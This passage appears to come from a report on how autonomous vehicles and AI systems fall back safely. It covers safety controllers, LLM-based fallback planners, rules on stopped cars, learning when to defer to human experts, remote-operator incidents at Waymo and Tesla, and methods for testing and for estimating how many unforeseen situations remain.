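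This kind of monitor checks conditions that somebody listed, so it can miss a mattress on a dry road at noon. The model may also have failed to learn something within the domain, as with the unrecognised traffic sign. Hodge and colleagues add that developers should decide in advance what the system does immediately after an alert, how to assess the alert's impact and how to fix the cause.

### A simple controller behind a learned planner

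A learned planner may handle ordinary traffic well, but nobody can check its response to every scene. Engineers can pair it with a much simpler safety controller and a switch that selects which one controls the car. This arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, dates from work by Lui Sha and colleagues in the 1990s.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry that its planner has misjudged. The safety controller takes 0.2 seconds to engage and then brakes at 5 m/s², so the car travels 4 m before braking and 40 m while braking, or 44 m in total. The designer adds a margin of 6 m. The switch checks the distance ten times a second, and the car travels 2 m between checks. With 52 m left, the switch lets the planner continue, because 50 m will remain at the next check. With 50 m left, it hands control to the safety controller, and the car stops 6 m short of the lorry.

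The switch does not need to determine why the planner selected continuing. Its calculation is short enough for engineers to test thoroughly, or to prove correct under stated assumptions. The switch can still make the car brake for a harmless plastic bag, and a larger margin makes such unnecessary takeovers more common.

A more serious weakness is that the controller has to be told what to avoid. If its list of obstacles comes from the same perception software the planner uses, the list will contain the same mistakes, so the controller should have at least one independent source, such as raw lidar distances. Even those may not help with water, because its surface could look like drivable road. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) points out that methods of this type need a precise model of the environment and explicit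 definitions of failure, which are not always available in the open world.

### Backup hardware

A fallback won't work if the fault that triggers it also disables the parts it needs. Dietterich gave the example of Google's car, which had a backup system to slow it down and pull it over if the computers lost power.

How much a company must duplicate depends on what the car should do after a fault. If the main computer fails and the car has to drive on to the next exit, the backup computer must still recognise objects, predict their movement and plan a route. If the car only has to stop in lane, the backup may need little more than a forward sensor, steering and brakes. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) turns this into a method for choosing parts. Its model rates each capability by the weakest layer it needs, so a car whose steering has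 failed is rated unable to pull over, however good its sensors and computers are. The model also checks each direction separately, because a car can have enough sensors overall and still leave uncovered the side where it needs to stop.

The method was applied to an invented Level 4 car. Removing parts rarely left a safe design, but moving sensors or combining functions did more often. The cheapest of these designs cut estimated lifetime cost by 5.55%. These figures come from assumed costs and performance, so they are weak evidence about any real vehicle. The more useful result is that a company has to choose its hardware and fallbacks together, since saving on backups may leave stopping in lane as the only option.

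### AESOP and FORTRESS

Engineers cannot write a fallback for every situation. A language model may identify a burning roof as a bad place to land even if nobody programmed that rule, but it can take seconds to answer. Two research systems deal with this delay in different ways.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system for robots such as drones. It gives a large language model time to respond when the robot meets an unfamiliar scene. A small, fast model converts a description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and AESOP compares this with embeddings of past scenes. If none is similar, AESOP prompts the large language model to decide whether to continue or which fallback to use. Meanwhile, the robot follows the shared opening of several recovery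 plans. The plans are identical for as long as the model might take to respond, then branch towards different stopping places, so the robot can still follow whichever one the model chooses. In practice, the robot usually slows down to keep these options open.

The researchers prove that a robot that starts with a feasible recovery plan will always have at least one, assuming that it moves as its equations predict and that the model's answer arrives within the time allowed. This is the rule about safe stops, extended to account for the model's delay.

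In 500 simulated drone scenarios, AESOP always reached the landing place the language model had chosen. A planner that kept a fallback but ignored the time the model takes to answer succeeded in 23% of scenarios, and one that looked for a fallback only after the alarm succeeded in 15%. The comparison is strong evidence for planning around the delay, but it doesn't measure whether the model chose a good landing place. In a separate test on written air-taxi scenes, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer, but GPT-4 took an average of 18.9 seconds when the researchers timed it for their real drone, which they flew with the faster GPT-3.5.

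FORTRESS, developed by Ganai and colleagues, does its slow work while the robot is operating normally, before any alarm. One model looks for possible stopping places in the camera image, and another lists general dangers, such as "near human" or "high temperature". The system then uses embeddings to measure how close a description is to each danger, and sets limits on that closeness using scenes already known to be safe. This lets it accept a ladder but avoid a person standing on one.

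After an alarm, FORTRESS looks for the path τ that solves

minimise over τ: the maximum of θ_h(x) over all dangers h and all positions x on τ,

where θ_h(x) is above zero if position x is too close to danger h. Suppose one path scores −0.2 everywhere except for a single point at +0.1 beside a burning roof, and another scores −0.05 throughout. The first looks better on average, but its worst point is unsafe, so FORTRESS takes the second.

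In a simulated city, FORTRESS planned safe drone landings on roofs more than 90% of the time. It failed when every roof had something dangerous on it. On written scenes for self-driving cars, its best version recognised 83% of unsafe descriptions and 98% of safe ones, and took about 0.01 seconds. The reasoning model o4-mini, when asked directly, recognised slightly more of the unsafe descriptions (88%), but it raised more false alarms, recognising 85% of the safe ones, and took 2.7 seconds.

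Neither team tested fallback driving in a car. Sinha and colleagues used simulated car scenes only to test whether the system detected anomalies. The table shows how far a car at 65 mph would travel during the delays the two teams measured on drone hardware.

| Step | Time | Distance at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| AESOP: describe the scene and compute its embedding | 0.05 s | 1.5 m |
| AESOP: get a decision from GPT-3.5 | 3.1 s | 90 m |
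| AESOP: get a decision from GPT-4 | 18.9 s | 548 m |
| FORTRESS, before an alarm: find stopping places | 5.8 s | 169 m |
| FORTRESS, after an alarm: check dangers and plan a path | 1.3 s | 37 m |

A drone can hover while it waits for an answer, but a car on a freeway keeps moving and might pass a gap on the shoulder before FORTRESS finds it. Cars have room for a more powerful computer, and newer models may answer faster. FORTRESS also keeps a fixed distance from each danger, and Ganai and colleagues leave merging into moving traffic to future work. For now, these methods seem better suited to slow vehicles, or to hazards visible from far away. A car that used one would still need an ordinary stopping plan in case the answer came late.

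### Avoiding the situation or responding to it

A company can also reduce the need for fallbacks by driving in fewer conditions. Fraunhofer IKS gives the example of a slow robotaxi that stays on well-tested routes at certain times of day. Engineers add conditions as tests show them to be safe. These limits mean less service for riders, as in San Antonio after the flood.

Some restrictions give up far fewer trips than others for each dangerous stop they prevent. Suppose a company runs a million trips a year, and 50 of them end in a dangerous stop. Heavy rain accounts for 30,000 trips and 30 of the dangerous stops, and light rain for 120,000 trips and 5 of the stops. Excluding heavy rain gives up 3% of trips to avoid 60% of the dangerous stops, or 1,000 trips for each stop avoided. Excluding light rain as well gives up 24,000 trips for each additional stop avoided.

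Some of the people who would have taken those trips will still travel. If many of them drive themselves through the rain, the restriction may only shift the risk to their own cars, and a company that counts only its own crashes won't see this. The right limit therefore depends on how safe the robotaxi is compared with the alternative in the same weather.

A company can make the response easier by refusing new trips when a storm is an hour away, so that fewer cars need somewhere to stop when it arrives. But prevention cannot replace a good response, because rain can start in the middle of a trip and strange objects turn up on clear days.

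### What the rules require of a stopped car

Standards define the minimal risk condition loosely. The January version of *Minimal risk condition* (2020), from the British standards body BSI, described a state that minimises the likelihood of a collision. The June version requires a stable, stopped condition, but its stated purpose is only to reduce the risk of a crash. It does not specify where the vehicle should stop.

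In June 2026 a UN forum voted for the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles, with support from the United States, China, the EU, Japan and Britain, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. One version falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) gave those members six months to object, and that version will be adopted unless more than one-fifth of them do.

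The UN drafts use the term "mitigated risk condition" instead. They specify when a car must reach this condition, but not how it should do so or where it should end up. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance under which the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. Its examples of acceptable end states include stopping in lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot.

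On that reading, a stop in lane satisfies the rule. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from the standards body SAE, points towards a stricter reading. It would make clear that a car leaving its operational design domain must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules. A live freeway lane would rarely qualify. The requirement would apply whether or not the system can call on a human user.

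A good argument for allowing stops in lane is that a car with damaged sensors may be unable to change lanes safely. A strict duty to clear the road could make it move when it should stay still, and the Cruise car made that mistake. Suppose moving to the shoulder with a failed side sensor carries a 2% chance of a collision, while waiting in lane for help carries a 0.1% chance on a quiet street and a 5% chance on a freeway at night. If the collisions would be equally severe, the car should stay in its lane on the street and move to the shoulder on the freeway.

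The two positions may differ less than they seem to, because SAE's wording requires the car to aim for a safe location but not always to reach one. A workable rule could require the car to stop in the safest place it can still reach, and require the company to record why the car could not reach a safer one. That would also prevent a company from fitting so little backup hardware that its cars always stop in lane.

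Regulators would need data on bad stops to enforce such a rule, but the draft may not provide it. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on reporting failures to reach a mitigated risk condition, notes that the draft does not require a report when a car reaches the condition in an unsafe place, which it does not define. The draft also does not require a report of conflicts with other road users on the way there. A car that stopped just beyond a blind bend could therefore count as a success under this provision.

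## Handing the decision to a person

A self-driving car that has stopped often needs a person to get it moving again, and a quick answer from a person can sometimes prevent the stop. A pharmacy's chatbot can pass a difficult question to a pharmacist. Handing over the decision helps only if the person is likely to do better than the system and can reply before the delay does more harm than the system's error would have.

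### The deferral rule

Chow's rule compares the system's confidence with a fixed cost of abstaining. That can go wrong when abstaining means asking an expert, because the expert also makes mistakes, and makes more of them on some questions than on others. Narasimhan therefore adds the expert's accuracy to the rule. The system should defer when

P(person is right | x) − c > P(system is right | x),

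where x is the input and c is the cost of asking and waiting, as a share of the cost of an error. If an error costs £100 and a pharmacist's time costs £10, c is 0.1. The table applies the rule to two questions, with invented figures.

| Question | Chatbot right | Pharmacist right | Pharmacist's accuracy less c | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can I take these two medicines together? | 85% | 99% | 89% | Pharmacist |
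| Which delivery company has my parcel? | 60% | 55% | 45% | Chatbot |

No threshold on the chatbot's confidence alone gives both results, because a threshold high enough to send the first question to the pharmacist would also send the second. The chatbot may still do better to abstain on the second question, since 60% accuracy is not very high.

The rule extends easily to several experts. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) assigns each expert a consultation fee, and the best choice is the expert whose expected loss from errors plus fee is lowest.

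### How a system learns when to defer

To learn the rule, a system needs examples that include both the correct answer and the person's answer. The simplest method, which Raghu and colleagues suggested in 2019, is to train a separate model to predict when the person will be right.

Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) uses one model for both jobs, a classifier with an extra label that means "defer". Training it directly on the cost of its decisions is impractical. As *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) explains, that cost jumps whenever a decision changes, so it gives the training process no gradual slope to follow. Mozannar and Sontag replaced it with a smooth function. If asking is free, a simple version of the loss for one example is

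−ln p(correct label) − h × ln p(defer),

where h is 1 if the person was right on that example and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that images of a certain kind show a cyclist 70% of the time and a pedestrian 30% of the time, and that a person labels 90% of them correctly. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities for "cyclist", "pedestrian" and "defer" are in the ratio 0.7 : 0.3 : 0.9, or about 37%, 16% and 47%. The model therefore defers, which is correct because the person is right 90% of the time and the model's best guess, "cyclist", would be right only 70% of the time. Mozannar and Sontag proved that a model that fully minimises their loss follows the best possible deferral rule.

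According to Narasimhan, including a fee in this loss makes the model fit its training data badly and spread its probability almost evenly over the labels. He proposes training without the fee and subtracting it afterwards. In the example, the developer can recover the person's accuracy from the model's output, since 0.474/(1 − 0.474) = 0.90, and then subtract c. The developer can also change c without retraining, for instance when the experts are busy.

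The person's accuracy can also change. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that most research learns the deferral rule once, from stored examples. A rule learned from rested staff may send too many cases to tired staff. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) gives the system a running total of the person's workload and sets limits on it. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests a method that keeps learning while experts come and go and their accuracy drifts, in the extreme case between perfect and random.

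### Deferring to a busy expert

In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study a language model that can pass questions to a queue for human experts. Each question added to the queue delays others, so the model should defer less readily as the queue grows.

Their main experiment sets a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for asking an expert, and 0.03 for each round of waiting. One new question arrives per round, but the experts finish a question in only 35% of rounds. The table, calculated from these figures, includes only the new question's own wait. The full rule also includes the delay to later questions, and this usually lowers the thresholds further.

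| Questions already waiting | Expected wait (rounds) | Cost of asking and waiting | Defer if the model's accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 3 | 10.4 | 0.56 | 44% |
| 7 | 21.9 | 0.91 | 9% |

The system also has to learn how accurate the model is, which it can do only by deferring to the expert, because nobody checks the answers it accepts. If the model gets the first few questions of one type right by chance, a system that relies on average results may stop deferring those questions and never discover its mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious estimate, the lowest accuracy reasonably consistent with the expert's answers so far. A type of question with few checked answers gets a low estimate, so the system keeps deferring those questions until the evidence improves.

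They measured the model's confidence by generating 20 answers and counting how many agreed. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, agreement was a poor guide to accuracy. Even when all 20 answers agreed, Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time. A method that used the agreement score without correcting it had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss on these questions as the best learning method, although it did well on mathematics. All of these results assume that the experts are always right.

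### Algorithms that ask for help less and less often

A chatbot can learn from a few wrong answers, but a car can't make up for a fatal crash by driving well afterwards. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider an agent that has to learn without causing irreparable harm. At each step it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. If μ_t is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet, the probability of avoiding it throughout T steps is

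μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T.

An agent that takes a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe 5,000 times has only a 0.7% chance of avoiding it (0.999^5000). The total risk therefore has to be small, not just the average.

To learn anything from the mentor's answers, the agent has to apply them to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume this is fairly safe. If the agent is in situation x and copies what the mentor would do in x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most L × (the distance between x and x′), where L is a constant. They call this assumption local generalisation.

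Handing the decision to a person is not enough by itself. There is a proof that, in the worst case, an agent that asks a mentor for help in a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and picks the safe action in each one independently. An answer in one section then gives no information about the others, and there are more sections than questions, so the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, and these risks accumulate until a catastrophe is almost certain.

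The task becomes possible if the mentor also follows one of a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It keeps a weighted list of candidate policies. At random moments it asks the mentor, and it lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the answer.
2. At other times it picks a policy according to the weights and looks up the action that the policy proposes.
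3. It searches for the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose that same action. If even that one is too different, it asks the mentor. Otherwise it acts.

The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each mistake is. As T grows, the agent becomes almost as safe as the mentor, and the share of steps in which it asks for help approaches zero.

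Both happen very slowly if a situation has many features. With n features and T steps, the proven limit on the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), and the limit on the gap in safety shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)). Over a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, the limits for one feature are questions in 10% of steps and a gap of 0.01. For ten features, they are questions in 72% of steps and a gap of 0.52, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. These figures are not predictions, but a car needs far more than ten features to describe a street.

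In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to agents whose actions affect what they encounter next, such as a car that can turn into a flooded street. The agent must also do its job well, so it can't stay safe just by refusing to move. They describe their limits as "only barely sublinear" when there are many features, and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Giving the agent a set of examples at the start could considerably reduce the number of questions.

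The algorithm also has to measure the distance between situations perfectly, which is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. The detectors in the CoinRun experiments were far from perfect.

Finally, the proofs assume a mentor who replies before the agent acts and is almost always safe. The 2024 paper suggests that it may be better to avoid applications where no such mentor exists. Robotaxi companies rely on remote staff who are sometimes wrong or too busy to reply.

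### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

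At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo disclosed that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for its entire fleet (CBS News, *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*). The fleet had more than 2,500 cars around the time of the blackout (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). There were 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections.

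The total number of delays was much higher. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or more that day. Workers had to remove about 60 cars by hand. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another delayed firefighters on their way to the burning substation.

City officials also had trouble reaching Waymo. Emergency dispatchers phoned the company 31 times. At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted its chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026). Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m. Koopman told Fortune that the episode was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended service as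 soon as the trouble began.

Accounts of the cause differ. CBS News reports that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base, but Waymo mentions only the backlog. Soon afterwards, Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars lost their connection, that they rejected everything the agents suggested, or that the company managed its queue badly. The backlog is the best-supported explanation because Waymo confirmed it, though some cars may also have lost their connection. Smith adds that sorting requests poorly can cause longer delays than having too few staff. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so an agent who answered requests in order of arrival might have cleared a car to move while another robotaxi was still blocking it.

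### A queue of stopped cars

An example with invented numbers, not Waymo's, shows how quickly such a system can fail. Each car in a fleet of 1,000 sends one request an hour, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds on average. That is 30,000 seconds of work an hour, enough to keep 8.3 agents busy, and the company employs 12. If the requests are independent and vary in length, about one in six has to wait, for an average of eight seconds.

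If the traffic lights fail and each of the 1,000 cars on the road needs help ten times an hour, the cars will send 10,000 requests an hour. Handling them all would take 84 agents, and 12 agents can handle only 1,440.

A waiting car sends no further requests, so the queue stops growing once most of the fleet is in it. The agents free 1,440 cars an hour, and each drives for about six minutes before it needs help again. At any moment, about 144 cars are moving and 856 are stopped, each for about 36 minutes. The queue would reach nearly 800 cars after a quarter of an hour.

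Doubling the staff would leave only 288 cars moving. Halving the number of requests per car would have the same effect and is probably cheaper. The best remedy is to answer each shared question once for all the cars. "Are the traffic lights out in this district?" has the same answer for every car there, so one agent could settle it in 30 seconds. Waymo's main fix after the blackout took this approach by sending its cars information about power outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively.

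A company that staffs for an average day assumes that its cars will need help independently of one another. An unfamiliar event such as a blackout, flood or earthquake affects much of the fleet at once and slows the police and recovery crews who would otherwise help. A developer should therefore test whether its remote staff could handle the worst hour it can foresee. The computer scientist Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, told Cyprus Mail that the federal government should regulate remote operations and require a backup for catastrophic failures.

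A car can also use the deferral rule to decide how long to wait for confirmation. Suppose crossing a dark intersection has a 0.10% chance of a crash without confirmation and a 0.05% chance with it. If a crash does 10,000 units of harm, confirmation prevents 5 units on average. If blocking the intersection does 1 unit of harm a minute, confirmation is worth a wait of up to five minutes. If the wait would be 36 minutes, the car should cross without asking, or pull over and wait where it does less harm.

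Smith argues that this choice affects how regulators should classify the system. He thinks a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane until somebody answers, when a human driver would not, is arguably Level 3 rather than Level 4, because it depends on a person to finish the job.

Complaints continued after the December repairs. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that, after gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July, Lurie asked for statewide standards for driverless cars in emergencies and at major events. That gridlock may have had a different cause.

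### The wrong answer in Austin

Even a prompt reply can make things worse. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five ordinary passenger cars also passed the bus. There was no crash. Waymo had recalled its software over school buses a month earlier.

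The car was already doing the right thing when it asked. Its mistake was to treat the agent's answer as settling the matter, when it should have combined the answer with its own evidence. Suppose it had estimated a 90% chance that the bus was loading, and that agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the bus is loading is

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 32%.

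If passing a loading bus does 1,000 units of harm and waiting does 20, the car should wait unless the chance that the bus is loading is below 2%. One "No" from an agent would bring the chance that low only if agents were wrong less than about once in 440 answers. A second agent's "No" would bring it down to 2.4%, but only if the two agents' errors were independent, and they may not be if both agents are looking at the same unclear picture. The NTSB has not published the car's actual estimate, which may have been much lower than 90%.

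A car should therefore require more support for an agent's advice to move past a possible hazard than for advice to stay stopped, which is usually harmless to follow for a short time. That support could be a second opinion or a change in what the car's own sensors detect.

### What companies disclose about their remote staff

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, includes the Austin case and draws on letters that Markey sent to seven companies in February 2026. All seven refused to disclose how often their cars need help, and they gave very different figures for the delay in sending information between a car and an agent.

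| Company | One-way delay |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 milliseconds on average, 500 at worst |
| Waymo | 150 milliseconds for agents in the US, 250 for agents abroad |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from car to agent, 80 from agent to car |
| Zoox | 333 milliseconds at worst |
| Aurora and Tesla | No figure given |

The missing request rates probably matter more than these delays. A quarter of a second makes little difference to a car that has already stopped, and the long waits in San Francisco came from the queue. In the example above, the request rate determined whether nearly all the cars kept moving or most of them stood still. Without that rate, a regulator can't calculate whether a company has enough agents for a bad day.

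Half of Waymo's agents work abroad, and they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office asks whether the agent in the Austin case had a US licence, and whether a slow connection had shown them outdated information. That agent was in Michigan, so neither overseas staffing nor the longer delay on overseas connections explains the error.

The companies replied that remote advice cannot make their cars do something dangerous. Zoox said that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo made the weaker claim that its system can reject a suggestion if it judges that appropriate. The Austin case shows that this protection can fail. A car can reject bad advice only if it detects that the advice is bad, and it usually asks for advice when it is unsure. A car that rejects too much advice may stay stuck while an agent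 tries to move it.

Several companies added that their cars will often pull over if they cannot reach an agent in time. This is sensible, but the car must be able to find a safe place by itself.

### When the remote person drives

Tesla told Markey's office in March 2026 that its remote staff can also drive a car, at up to 10 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in Austin that apparently happened while remote staff were driving. In July 2025 a safety monitor in the car asked for help. The remote operator took over, sped up, and drove over the kerb into a metal fence. In January 2026 another operator hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. Both cars had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers.

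The two crashes show that driving a car remotely is harder than answering a question, though we can't calculate a crash rate from them because Tesla has not disclosed how often its staff drive remotely. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, a car with that delay in each direction travels 2.7 metres between an obstacle appearing and the operator's command arriving, even if the operator reacts instantly. The low speed limit reduces the damage but doesn't improve the operator's view.

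### When the user is the checker

Most chatbots have no expert to take over, so the decision passes to the user. The deferral rule still applies, and the user may be less accurate than the chatbot. In Bean and colleagues' medical study, people who made the final judgement with a model's help did far worse than the models alone.

Users also tend to trust chatbots too much. In experiments published in 2025, Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read a language model's usual explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. They overestimated the model's accuracy less when the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's confidence.

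Expressing doubt can also change how people use a chatbot's answers. In 2024 Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. Zhou and colleagues found the same year that people relied heavily on a model's answers whether or not the wording expressed certainty. People will probably take an answer as confident if it doesn't mention any doubt.

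Warnings are useful only if they appear mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and 20 are wrong. If it expresses doubt about 25, including 15 of the wrong ones, a user who checks those 25 will catch three-quarters of the errors. If it attaches the same warning to all 100, the user has to check everything or, more likely, will stop reading the warnings. Useful warnings therefore depend on the detection methods described earlier, and they can't help with errors the model is consistently confident about.

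Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people wait for an AI's suggestion, request it, or decide for themselves before seeing it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the ones that worked best. A company that added such a step to every answer might lose users to a less careful competitor. It could save the step for questions where an error would be serious. For example, a user asking about a medicine might have to enter the dose on the packet before the chatbot gives its own figure.

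## Testing for situations nobody listed, and checking repairs on the road

A developer who knows about flooded roads can simulate one and check that the car stops, but nobody can write that kind of test for a situation nobody has thought of. Developers can still imitate such a situation by hiding something from the system, and they can use the surprises a fleet has already had to estimate how many are still to come.

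### Withholding whole categories from training

The developer removes every example of one category, such as horses, from the training data, trains the system, and then tests it on horses. These are new to the system, even though the engineers know about them. The developer repeats this with other categories and compares the results. Suppose a detector catches 99% of the objects in each of eleven withheld categories and 51% of those in a twelfth. Its average is 95%, but the result for the twelfth is the most useful because it identifies a kind of unfamiliar object that the detector often misses.

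Developers can easily fail to withhold a category completely. If they delete only the label "horse" and leave unlabelled horses in the background of the training images, the network may learn to treat them as scenery. A network that another company first trained on photographs from the web has probably processed thousands of horses. A team that adjusts its detector after every test also gradually fits it to the withheld categories, so the team should save a few of those categories for one final test.

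Developers can withhold conditions and places from training as well as objects, such as all snow or a whole city. Removing a subject from a language model's training text is much harder, because mentions of it may be scattered through trillions of words. Jung and Gonen's invented concepts avoid this problem, since no training text describes them. Developers who train a chatbot to abstain can also withhold a type of question. For example, they can train it on questions with missing details and test it on questions with false premises.

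All of these tests share a weakness because engineers can only withhold things they know about. A real surprise may be less like the training data than anything they withheld.

### Altering scenes and injecting faults

In simulation, a developer can change parts of a recorded drive, such as the light, a pedestrian's speed or the position of a lorry that hides a sign. Volvo tested 20 variations of the Tempe crash this way. Ten features with five settings each give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible scenes. However, fewer than 50 well-chosen scenes can include every pair of settings, which catches failures that occur only when two conditions are combined.

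One of Waymo's failures in 2026 involved two conditions together: a police officer directing traffic and a blocked view of that officer. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the recall filing in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, describes a car that correctly stopped for the officer in May. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer. When the intersection ahead cleared, the car drove on without a new signal and collided with another vehicle. The software had not reliably kept following the officer's instruction while the officer was out of view. The car would have passed a test with a visible officer and might also have passed one with a blocked view and no officer.

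A simulator contains only what its programmers put into it. If nobody has modelled how floodwater appears in lidar data, running a million more scenes will not show how the car responds to it.

Fault injection means breaking part of a system on purpose to test the rest. Engineers can switch off a camera, delay messages between computers, or shift a lane edge on the map. They can also corrupt the output of one stage of the software without deciding what might cause the error. For example, changing an object's label every half second would have revealed that Uber's software discarded the object's earlier positions when the label changed, even if no engineer had thought of a pedestrian with a bicycle. The same approach works on the organisation around the cars. A company could send its remote staff ten times the usual number of requests and measure how long the cars wait.

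To test a chatbot with a search tool, a developer can make the tool return an empty result, a document about a different person with the same name, or an error message. The developer then checks whether the chatbot abstains or answers from memory.

### Counting surprises in operation

Once the cars are on the road, engineers can log every event that the software handled badly or flagged as strange, and sort the events by type. The Good–Turing estimate, which earlier gave a minimum error rate for birthdays, gives the chance that the next event will be of a new type. If 200 of 10,000 logged events are of types that have occurred exactly once, that chance is about 200/10,000, or 2%. If the fleet logs 500 events a week, engineers should expect about ten of them to be of new types.

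The estimate depends on how the engineers define a type. If they group mattresses and ladders together as "debris", fewer types will have occurred only once and the estimate will fall, although the road has not changed. A reasonable rule is to group two events if the same behaviour would handle both. The log also misses some events, because a car that mistakes a horse for a cyclist and passes it safely may record nothing unusual. The company should therefore also have people review a random sample of ordinary driving. A new city or the first snow of the year makes the old estimate unreliable.

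The 2% chance of meeting a new type may fall quickly or slowly, depending on how rare the unmet types are. Suppose there are 200 of them, each with a chance of 1 in 10,000 per event. After another 10,000 events, the fleet will have met about 63% of them, and if engineers fix each one, the chance of a new type falls from 2% to 0.74%. Now suppose there are 20,000 unmet types, each with a chance of 1 in a million. The total is still 2%, but another 10,000 events reveal only 1% of the types, and the chance falls only to 1.98%. Koopman described this problem in a 2018 paper, *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling*. If most surprises are this rare, fixing them one at a time achieves very little, and the car needs general fallbacks that work without identifying the problem. A developer can find out which case is closer by recalculating the estimate every few months.

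### What mileage can prove

A company may prefer to argue from results and point out that its cars have driven a long way without killing anyone. Let λ be the true number of deaths per mile, and suppose that deaths occur independently at a constant rate. The chance of no deaths in n miles is then e^(−λn). The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of such a clean record satisfies e^(−λn) = 0.05, so

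λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n.

This is the 95% upper bound, so to show a rate below one death per 100 million miles, a company needs 3 × 100 million = 300 million miles without a death. A single death raises the bound to about 4.7/n and the required distance to about 470 million miles. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used this reasoning with the US death rate of the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and got 275 million miles. They calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

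Waymo has a much bigger fleet. Its published totals for five metropolitan areas add up to about 271 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, so even a perfect record over that distance would not quite be enough. Those miles also come from many versions of the software. At two million miles a week, the figure NHTSA gave for October 2025, a single version would need almost three years to cover 300 million miles, and Waymo changes its software far more often. So the company has to argue that evidence from older versions still applies to the current one.

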